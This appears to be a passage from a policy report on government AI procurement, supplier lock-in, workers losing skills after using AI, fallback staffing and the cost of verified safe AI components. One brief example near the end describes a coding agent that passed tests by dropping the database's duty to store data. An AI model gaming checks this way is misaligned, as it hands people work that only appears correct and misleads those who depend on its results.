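GSA requires cloud providers to hold an authorisation from FedRAMP, the government's security review programme for cloud services, or to be in the process of getting one. It also advises agencies to build on approvals that other agencies have granted. Reusing approvals avoids repeat reviews, but it also makes each sale easier for a company that has already made one. A newcomer has to find an agency willing to go first. Classified work is even harder to enter, and Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting.

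The reviews may also provide less assurance than this effort suggests. ProPublica found that cloud companies pay the firms that assess them. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two of these firms had recommended a Microsoft product even though they could not fully vet it. One of the two denied this. FedRAMP also concerns the security of a cloud service, so a model can pass and still give wrong answers.

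### How strong was incumbency in the mainframe era?

OneGov is too new to show how often agencies stay with their first AI supplier, but there is good evidence from an earlier technology. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, compared successive federal inventories to reconstruct which mainframes each office acquired from 1972 to 1983. Among offices that had machines from only one maker, the share that bought from it again varied widely:

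| Existing maker | Bought from it again |
|---|---|
| Honeywell | 84% |
| Univac | 73% |
| Burroughs | 60% |
| IBM | 56% |
| Control Data | 46% |

IBM's figure is surprising because about 90% of its private customers stayed with it. Many people blamed Congress, where Jack Brooks, an influential committee member, reportedly preferred that agencies buy from IBM's rivals.

To separate incumbency from other influences, Greenstein used a statistical model in which the chance of choosing maker $j$ is

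$$P(j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

Here $u_j$ measures how attractive maker $j$ is to the office. It depends on whether the office already has one of the maker's systems, and on factors such as the size of the new system and whether the buyer is military. The main sample has 559 purchases, including some by offices with no previous system.

For makers other than IBM, having a system in the office added 2.84 to $u_j$, which multiplied the maker's odds of winning by about 17. If five makers were otherwise equal, each would have a 20% chance, but incumbency would raise one maker's chance to about 81%. (This leaves out smaller effects, such as the age of the existing system.)

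IBM had a similar advantage in offices with its newer 360 or 370 machines, but none in offices that had only older IBM machines. Programs written for the older machines did not move easily to the newer ones, so an office faced a difficult conversion even if it stayed with IBM. Greenstein concludes that incompatibility within IBM's own range hurt the company at least as much as any bias in purchasing.

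Once a maker had a system in an office, the amount the office had already invested with that maker made little difference to the maker's advantage. Greenstein suggests that most switching costs may have been one-time costs, such as training staff and setting up the operating system. If AI works the same way, a \$1 trial could give a supplier much of the advantage of a large contract.

Greenstein's data can't show how much of the incumbent's advantage came from switching costs, because satisfied customers also buy again. Language models are more compatible than 1970s mainframes, since a rival's model can read the same instructions. The mainframe comparison fits stored projects, custom assistants and staff habits better than the model itself.

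An incumbent can also benefit if the agency never holds a competition. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, found that an agency's choice between the two depended on the value of the purchase, how many vendors could compete for it, and whether the agency had long experience with the incumbent.

### Should agencies count switching costs when they compare bids?

In the 1970s, GSA often compared mainframe bids without counting the cost of converting an agency's programs. Agencies complained that this led to unnecessary switches. After a 1980 GAO audit showed that conversion could be expensive, GSA began adding the estimated conversion cost to bids from rivals with incompatible machines.

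*Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) shows that this can cost the government more. Suppose one maker can supply a computer for 90 and another for 100, and switching between them costs 20. A share $m$ of offices uses the higher-cost maker.

If GSA ignores switching costs, the maker whose cost is 90 bids just under 100 and wins every contract. Offices leaving the other maker each pay 20 more to convert, so the average cost per office is $100 + 20m$, where $m$ is the share of offices that switch.

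If GSA counts switching costs, every office stays where it is, and each maker can charge its own customers more. The 90 maker charges just under 120, because its rival would cost those customers 100 plus 20. The 100 maker charges just under 110. The average cost is therefore $120 - 10m$. Ignoring switching costs is cheaper when

$$100 + 20m < 120 - 10m, \quad\text{or}\quad m < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

So unless more than two thirds of offices already use the high-cost maker, the government saves money by committing to ignore real switching costs. Cabral and Greenstein also find that counting only part of these costs is sometimes best.

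Their model assumes identical products, but language models differ from one another. An agency that leaves testing costs out of its comparison still has to test, and may be tempted to skip testing if nobody has budgeted for it.

### Rules for keeping suppliers replaceable

Current US policy tries to make switching cheaper. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers the whole life of a contract:

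| Stage | What agencies must or should do |
|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Should ask for portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices |
| Writing the contract | Must include protections against lock-in, such as handing over knowledge and giving the agency rights to code and models made for it |
| Using the system | Must be able to test it regularly, with data the supplier can't see |
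| Ending the contract | Should agree how to transfer data as soon as they decide not to renew |

OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier return to the old version if it doesn't. With a hosted model, the supplier can return to the old version only while the provider still serves it.

The memorandum applies to contracts solicited on or after 30 September 2025 and to older contracts extended after that date. GSA announced the first three OneGov AI offers in August 2025. The memorandum exempts national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. However, bundling a model with software that customers already use is one of the easier ways to lock them in. OMB also tells agencies to favour American AI, which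 leaves them fewer suppliers to switch to.

GSA has been drafting more specific terms. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have required suppliers to let agencies export all their data, including conversations and uploaded documents, in a form that another system could use. It would also have let agencies run their own automated tests on the live system at any time. Before replacing a model, the supplier would have had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the agency access to both versions for 30 days, or 15 for a minor change. An agency that needed 1,000 hours of human judgement to test the new model would need about six people working full time to finish in 30 days.

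The draft also gave the government ownership of any model that a supplier fine-tuned for it, while the supplier kept the base model. Ownership is of little use if the fine-tuned model can't run without base weights that the supplier won't release. The draft banned all foreign AI systems, including open-weight models from China and from France's Mistral.

GSA revised the draft after industry objected to parts of it. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

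Shared platforms are a more practical way to limit lock-in. GSA's USAi lets agencies try models from several companies for a platform fee plus the cost of use, so an agency can test an alternative before it needs one. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and later added other companies' models. Staff can switch chatbots on such a platform with little effort, but that doesn't make an application built on one model work with another.

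### Switching rights in Europe

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to leave, whatever their contract says. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge customers for switching.

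These rights cover public bodies as well as companies, and the Act's definition of a cloud service is probably broad enough to include hosted language models. But the Act's strongest duty, to help the customer get equivalent results from the new service, applies only to basic infrastructure such as servers and storage. Providers of other services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. A hospital could therefore take its prompts and conversations to a new provider, but it would have to find and fix any tasks that the new model did worse.

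The United Kingdom has made broader agreements with AI companies. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, neither of which is legally binding. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. Anthropic's engineers would work alongside civil servants so that the government could maintain the system itself. That should reduce the government's dependence on Anthropic's staff, though it would still need a model to run the assistant.

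### Do these protections work?

The most relevant audit concerns ordinary software. In November 2024, GAO reported that restrictive licences had raised costs or limited the choice of cloud provider at five of the six agencies it examined. Agencies had these problems even though they had long known about the risk of lock-in.

State contracts give another reason to doubt that government buying entrenches particular models. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, far longer than providers now keep a typical model version in service, so a state could use several models under one contract without holding a new competition.

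Contract terms also depend on someone enforcing them. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the American reliance on "regulation by contract" flexible but "profoundly inadequate". A right to export data is of little use to an agency that has never tried exporting its data or loading it into another system.

### Easy to change supplier, harder to change technology

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that federal buying has not entrenched one company's models. Agencies can choose among at least five suppliers at discounted prices, and OpenAI's renewal doesn't commit them to spend anything. Civilian agencies shut off Claude within days in March, and GSA now sells it again. But this evidence applies more to chatbots than to applications that agencies have built around a model.

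The same policies may still make government more dependent on unverified models as a class. Near-zero prices gave millions of employees a reason to try the models, and every supplier on GSA's list of chatbots sells the same basic technology. M-25-22 does not require agencies to keep a manual fallback, whereas EU banks must plan how they would leave a critical supplier. If all the available models shared a serious flaw, the right to switch between them would not help much.

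Making ordinary models easier to swap can put a guaranteed-safe component at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of a forced retirement, the component paid for itself in a little over eight months, partly because moving to the next ordinary model would have cost 150,000 anyway. If better purchasing rules cut that cost to 50,000 but don't change the cost of moving to the component, the component takes nearly twelve months to pay for itself.

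However, some of the rules would make it easier to switch to a guaranteed-safe component. OMB strongly encourages agencies to define the results they want and how to measure them, and requires them to use their own data for independent tests. An agency that does this has started writing the specification that such a component would need. OMB also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using an AI system, such as higher costs or worse performance. An agency could add the arrival of a safer alternative to that list now, with almost no effort.

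## Can an organisation go back to working without AI?

An organisation that depends on one AI model can replace it with a rival's after testing. If it depends on AI in general, a contract with a second AI provider doesn't help, and it needs people or older tools, such as spreadsheets and rule-based software, to do the work. The two kinds of dependence don't always occur together. A bank might need a year to approve a new model but still have staff who can process loans by hand the same day, while a call centre might change models in an hour but have nobody left who knows the products.

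Organisations can gradually lose the ability to work without AI. Suppose an insurer lets a model assess claims. The assessors who stay now check the model's decisions, and they get worse at deciding a claim from scratch. Experienced colleagues retire or lose their jobs, and new recruits learn only to review the model's output. Logs and search indexes that only software can use replace case summaries written for people. Because each claim now costs less to process, the insurer also takes on more claims than its old workforce could have handled. Refresher training may restore faded skills, but it can't replace the people who left or enable a small team to do the work of a much larger one.

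### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at finding growths?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared their unassisted colonoscopies in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

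| Unassisted colonoscopies | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

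However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

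Something other than skill may also have changed, because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain this if the software made up for only part of the loss, but a change in patients or workload would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The rate without AI fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance.

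Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the other two measures in the table did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, did not fall, though the doctors found only about 90 in total.

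### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

The most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 millimetres across.

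| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. But the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so they could have had a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

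Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary loss would be reassuring for an organisation that gives up AI permanently. It would be less reassuring in an emergency, when the first few days matter most, because the Norwegian results are averages over a longer period and could hide an early drop.

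Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which unassisted detection rates did not fall after doctors began using AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. Doctors in all these colonoscopy studies still examined the bowel themselves, which gave them much more practice than an assessor gets from reading a model's decision and clicking "approve".

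### Pilots can still steer but lose track of where they are

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could mostly still steer and read their instruments, even though only two ever practised with all the automation off.

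The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 finished the test without a significant error. Some forgot to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud. The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the system that normally warns of such failures. Nine pilots worked out the problem when the heading indicator went wrong, but 15 trusted the airspeed readings, all of which were wrong, until a stall warning went off. The pilots whose minds wandered most during the flights also made the most navigation errors.

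Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. *Flying the Needles* (2016) offers a better comparison. It had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flying without automation fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

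These two studies seem to conflict with Casner's finding that pilots can still steer. One reason may be that Casner counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and so would have missed a slight loss of precision. Either way, office work is more like navigation than steering. A claims assessor has to keep track of a case, notice when a figure looks wrong and decide what to do next, and the 747 pilots struggled with similar skills.

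### Can a few minutes with a chatbot make people worse?

Randomised experiments with language models have found losses after much shorter use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people solved fraction problems, and about half could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the answers. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. The people who had lost access solved 71% of those problems, compared with 77% in the control group.

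The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused this difference, although the groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand. The first experiment found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants probably removed more weak solvers from the control group.

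These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to forget how fractions work. The participants may have missed some practice, or stopped trying when the help disappeared. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and an employee whose job depends on the result would probably try harder. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse after it was gone.

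Research on calculators gives a reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think generative AI might be different because it can do the reasoning and writing as well as the arithmetic, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support. The calculator results may also depend on schools continuing to teach the underlying mathematics, whereas an employer that hires people only to supervise a model has less reason to teach them the work the model does.

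### The last generation that knows the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an early form of this problem in chemical plants and other automated factories. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest, including emergencies, to people. Operators spend months watching a machine do the work, then have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally.

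Bainbridge observed that the operators who monitored the first automated plants had once run such plants by hand, and that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An organisation in its first years with AI may therefore overestimate its ability to work without it. A drill could go well because half the staff remember the old job, but another drill ten years later could fail under the same written plan.

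There is little evidence yet on people who learn their job with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped less experienced doctors detect more adenomas. Its priority for future research is how training with AI affects doctors' later work without it.

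Even skilled people need to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A claims assessor who takes over from an AI agent may have to understand hundreds of half-finished cases before making any decisions.

### How many people would it take?

Skill is of little use if there are too few people. If an organisation receives $V$ cases a day and one trained person can handle $r$, the number of people it needs at work is

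$$N = \frac{V}{r}.$$

An organisation that handles 10,000 cases a day needs 250 trained people at work each day to do so without AI, if each person handles 40. If the service runs seven days a week, each person works five of them, and a tenth of staff are on leave or ill at any time, the organisation must employ about 390. If people are out of practice and manage only 30 cases a day, the number needed at work rises from 250 to 333.

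With fewer people, the unfinished cases accumulate quickly:

| Trained people at work | Cases handled a day | Unfinished cases after five days |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 0 |

Suppose the organisation has 100 trained people, and the AI system comes back after five days able to process 12,000 cases a day. After handling each day's new cases, it would clear 2,000 of the 30,000 unfinished ones, so the backlog would take another 15 days to clear.

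An organisation may have had only 100 people before it adopted AI, because it received 4,000 cases a day. If it now receives 10,000, rehiring all 100 would cover only 40% of the work. It could turn away the extra cases, but customers or patients may have come to depend on the larger service.

Handling only urgent cases by hand costs less. If one case in ten is urgent, 25 people are enough. But the organisation may also rely on the model to identify the urgent cases. A simple written rule, such as "any claim from someone without heating is urgent", would let staff sort cases without the model.

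### What happened when three AI services failed at once?

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed their services by about 9:15, while Grok took until about 10:05. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* puts the start of OpenAI's outage at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time, so the three outages overlapped for about an hour and a half.

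The outages affected chatbots and work tools, including Anthropic's API and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Companies that used several providers as a hedge could have lost three of them at once. Gemini users also complained of failed and slow responses, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage at the time. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

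An organisation can often wait out a 90-minute AI outage. If 10,000 cases arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, the outage delays fewer than 1,900 of them, and the system can catch up afterwards. An emergency call centre can't wait, but for most other organisations a short outage is a poor test of manual fallback, because staff can get through it without doing the work by hand.

Complaint counts suggest that disruptions are common, but they are a rough guide because a service with more users will get more complaints for the same fault. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* uses figures from Downdetector, a site where users report problems. ChatGPT received about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its typical daily number fell by almost half in the year to April 2026, although it had more than 900 million weekly users. Claude received about 315,000 reports in the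 first quarter of 2026 as its use grew.

Government bans are better evidence of what people do when AI is gone for longer. When some US military staff lost Claude, they went back to spreadsheets, which were slower but worked. In 2023 Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) measured the effect on software developers' public work on GitHub. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' total output. They did slightly less routine work, such as debugging, but the drop shrank over the following days.

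That is encouraging, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. The developers had done their jobs without it for years, few organisations had rebuilt their work around it, and some people could probably get around the ban. A similar ban now would affect teams whose coding agents write most of their software, and programmers who have never worked any other way.

### Does practice keep the fallback alive?

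Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. For the organisation with 10,000 cases a day, this could mean 250 people each working without AI for one day a month. Together they would handle 10,000 cases a month, or 5% of the total if there are 20 working days. The practice would take as much time as 12 or 13 full-time jobs, far less than keeping 250 people in reserve. But the organisation needs 250 suitable people doing other work, and managers who will release them all at once in an emergency.

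It is unclear how much practice without AI doctors need to keep their skills. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived. That practice may have preserved their skills, but if they did lose skill, it was not enough, and the cause may have been reduced attention more than forgetting. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

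Staff also need to feel free to practise working without AI. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on normal flights because they fear setting off the alerts airlines use to monitor them. An office that ranks staff by cases closed per hour would discourage manual practice in the same way. By contrast, the operators at one plant in Bainbridge's paper switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them.

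Drills can reveal practical problems, such as records that nobody can open without the AI system. They prepare people less well for surprises. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than those who hadn't, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge noted that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

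An organisation can also have staff judge a random sample of cases before they see the model's answer. This makes them do the reasoning themselves, much as asking for hints did in Liu's experiment, though nobody has shown that it preserves skill over years. It would also produce a growing set of test cases with human answers, which the organisation needs for its next change of model.

Retaining experienced staff is the surest way to keep knowledge that nobody has written down, but it is also the hardest to justify in a budget, because a reliable AI system leaves them little to do. They would also be best placed to specify what a guaranteed-safe component must do. If they leave before doing so, the fullest remaining record of the job may be the unverified model's past decisions, including its mistakes.

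### What European banks must plan for

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan how they would leave technology suppliers whose services support a critical or important function. These services could include a hosted language model that screens payments for fraud.

A firm must have an exit strategy in case the supplier fails, its service gets worse or the contract ends. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

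These exit rules deal mainly with dependence on a supplier. A bank could satisfy them by showing that it can move from one company's model to another's, even if none of its staff could review payments without one. A transition period also doesn't help if the supplier's service has stopped working or a court has ordered it to close.

DORA requires firms to have continuity plans and to test them at least once a year. In one of those tests, a bank could switch off every language model for a day and count how many payments its staff can review.

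## Could a guaranteed-safe component replace a deployed model?

In the cases so far, institutions that gave up a model either moved to another unverified model or went back to doing the work by hand. A guaranteed-safe component would be a third option, but someone would have to define the job exactly before building the component.

### What does a guarantee need?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

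1. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about.
2. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't. Either result assumes that the world model is right.

Some specifications need only a very simple world model. A verifier can prove that a program never pays out more than 5,000 using only the program and the range of possible inputs. Proving that no customer suffers hardship because of a wrong refusal would also require a model of what happens to customers after a refusal.

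Even with a correct proof, a safety guarantee can fail if the world model is wrong. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, so the guarantee holds over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

Good test results are not a guarantee of this kind, because they hold only while new cases resemble the tests.

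An ordinary model swap needs none of these three parts. Verint's old and new models took the same questions and source texts and did roughly the same job. A verified component for that job would need a formal definition of a correct answer, but Verint's graders disagreed about what counted as correct.

### What would the institution pay for?

The cost of moving to a verified component has five parts:

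| Cost | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| The swap | Connecting the component, retraining staff, running both systems side by side | Once |
| The specification | Finding out what people relied on the old system to do, and writing it down | Once, and when the rules change |
| The proof | Building the component and proving that it meets the specification | Once, and when the rules change |
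| Lost capability | Work the old model did that the component can't | Every month |
| Approval | A new security, safety or legal review | Once, and after significant changes |

In the switching rule used earlier, lost capability reduces the monthly gain $g$, and the other four make up the one-time cost $S_c$.

The specification is hard to write because people rarely record what they take for granted. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed the tests, presumably because nobody had thought to check that it stored data. A claims model may also have been doing something useful that nobody asked for, such as flagging when a customer files the same claim twice.

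Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could infer an old program's intended function from its code and refine the result with the program's users. This method mostly wouldn't work for replacing a language model, so the institution would have to rely on prompts, logs and staff memories.

Replacing a deployed model with a guaranteed-safe component loses capability because people and AI systems can do things they can't write down as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the way they recognise their own mother.

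### An insurer's claims agent

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark for claims decisions, separates the judgements in a claim from the calculation. Its worked example for medical insurance has ten yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the event fell within the insurance period and whether the policy waives the waiting period. Fixed rules then combine the answers to determine whether the insurer should pay, and how much.

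An insurer could specify the calculation exactly, but not all of the judgements:

| Duty | Can the insurer specify it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Calculate the payout from agreed amounts | Yes |
| Keep the payout between the contract's minimum and the policy limit | Yes |
| Reply and pay by the deadline | Yes |
| Check that the policy covered a given date | Yes, once somebody has established the date |
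| Send claims above a set amount to a person | Yes |
| Work out from a written account what happened | Not yet |
| Judge whether the account is believable | Not yet |
| Explain a refusal | Only what the letter must contain, not whether it is clear |

*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), a design for firms in Austria and Germany, makes a similar division. It treats the minimum and maximum payouts as fixed constraints and the type of claim as uncertain when the agent has to decide.

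*ATA* (2025) shows how translation software and a theorem prover could work together to decide insurance claims. The software translates the policy's terms into formal logic once, and experts can correct the result. It then translates each customer's claim into a set of facts, and the prover decides whether the policy covers them. A reviewer can trace every decision through the logic. But the software can still mistranslate a customer's account, and the prover's decision may then be wrong even though it follows logically from the facts it was given.

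*Governing the Edge* (2026) has the same weakness in underwriting, where an insurer decides whether to accept a customer. Under its strictest rules, an application goes to a person however confident the system is. These rules depend on details the software has extracted from the application, such as a driver's past violations. If the software misses a violation, a rule that depends on it won't apply.

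A component could take over part of the agent's work. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 daily claims arrive as structured data, such as hospital bills with standard codes, and the other 7,000 depend on a written account. A component could settle the 3,000 from start to finish. It could also do the arithmetic and enforce the limits and deadlines for all 10,000.

If the insurer removed the language model altogether, people would have to assess 7,000 accounts a day. If each person assessed 40 a day, this would take 175 people working every day, which could easily cost more than the component saves.

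If the insurer keeps a model to read the accounts, the reading errors remain. Suppose each account requires four judgements and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right in $0.98^4 \approx 92\%$ of claims, so about 540 claims a day reach the proved calculation with at least one wrong fact. The component would still limit the damage, because no misreading could make it pay more than the policy allows.

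Under these assumptions, the component covers the rules for every claim but the whole decision for only 30%. The true share depends on how an insurer's claims arrive. An outside supplier would also need each insurer's rules, which may be confidential. *InsClaimBench* withholds its full list for that reason.

### Do retirements give a verified product an opening?

Frequent forced retirements increase a guaranteed-safe component's cost advantage. In the earlier example, an ordinary move cost 150,000 and a move to the component cost 400,000. With a retirement every year, five years of ordinary moves would cost 750,000. A component that lasted those five years would save 350,000 before upkeep, even if it were no safer. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that developers have to repeat rigorous testing for each new AI system but could reuse specifications and verification methods.

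The insurer in the example would save less than this. It would probably change its policy terms during those five years, and each change would need a new specification and proof. If it kept a language model to read customers' accounts, it would still have to replace that model at every retirement.

When a provider retires a model, most customers don't look for something different. In Kim's study, only 8% of migrations went to another provider, and those customers still chose another AI model.

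Adoption could still grow over time even if few customers switch each year, because a customer who owns a verified component doesn't face the next model retirement. No data show that adoption would reach even 8% a year, but if 8% of the remaining insurers adopted a component at each yearly retirement and none went back, 34% would have one after five years and 57% after ten.

### Would buyers choose a less capable product?

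The Pentagon and OpenRouter's programmers showed that organisations can change models. But they mostly moved to models that were at least as capable or had fewer restrictions, so their choices don't show that buyers would accept a less capable product in exchange for safety. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists non-adoption as a separate barrier, alongside missing tools and high costs.

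The insurer's choice would vary by duty. It loses no capability by giving the payout calculation to a proved program, which should be more accurate than a language model and cheaper to run. But an ordinary tested program could do that calculation too, so the insurer has to decide whether a proof is worth paying for on top of good testing. For most software it hasn't been, because proofs took so much work that they usually cost more than the bugs, as Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025).

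Leo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, thinks this reasoning is out of date. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that verification stops adding work once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software. In de Moura's example, a company that spends months testing code for new AI hardware could finish in hours if AI delivered the code with a proof.

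That would give buyers a commercial reason to want proofs, at least where they already pay for long testing. A medical device manufacturer might save months, while teams that skip testing when they change models would save almost nothing.

### How cheap have proofs become?

seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, is the usual benchmark for how much work it used to take to prove software correct. According to *Prediction*, the proof took 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line.

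Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines. They went from an idea to a finished proof in 102 days and found 11 bugs in the kernel. If both researchers worked on it every day, the project took about 0.03 person-days per line, a sixteenth of the seL4 figure. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties, and it excludes the cost of computing.

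Other projects in 2026 were faster still:

- Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 widely used libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The work took a few weeks.
- *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a compiler proof that took five days and 114 prompts from one person, who had never used AI for this kind of work.
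- In mathematics, Claude took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same in 2024.

AI can also write specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of 62 cents and 28 minutes per program. It contrasts this with an earlier project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying a real-world parser for security certificates, though that was a different and probably harder task.

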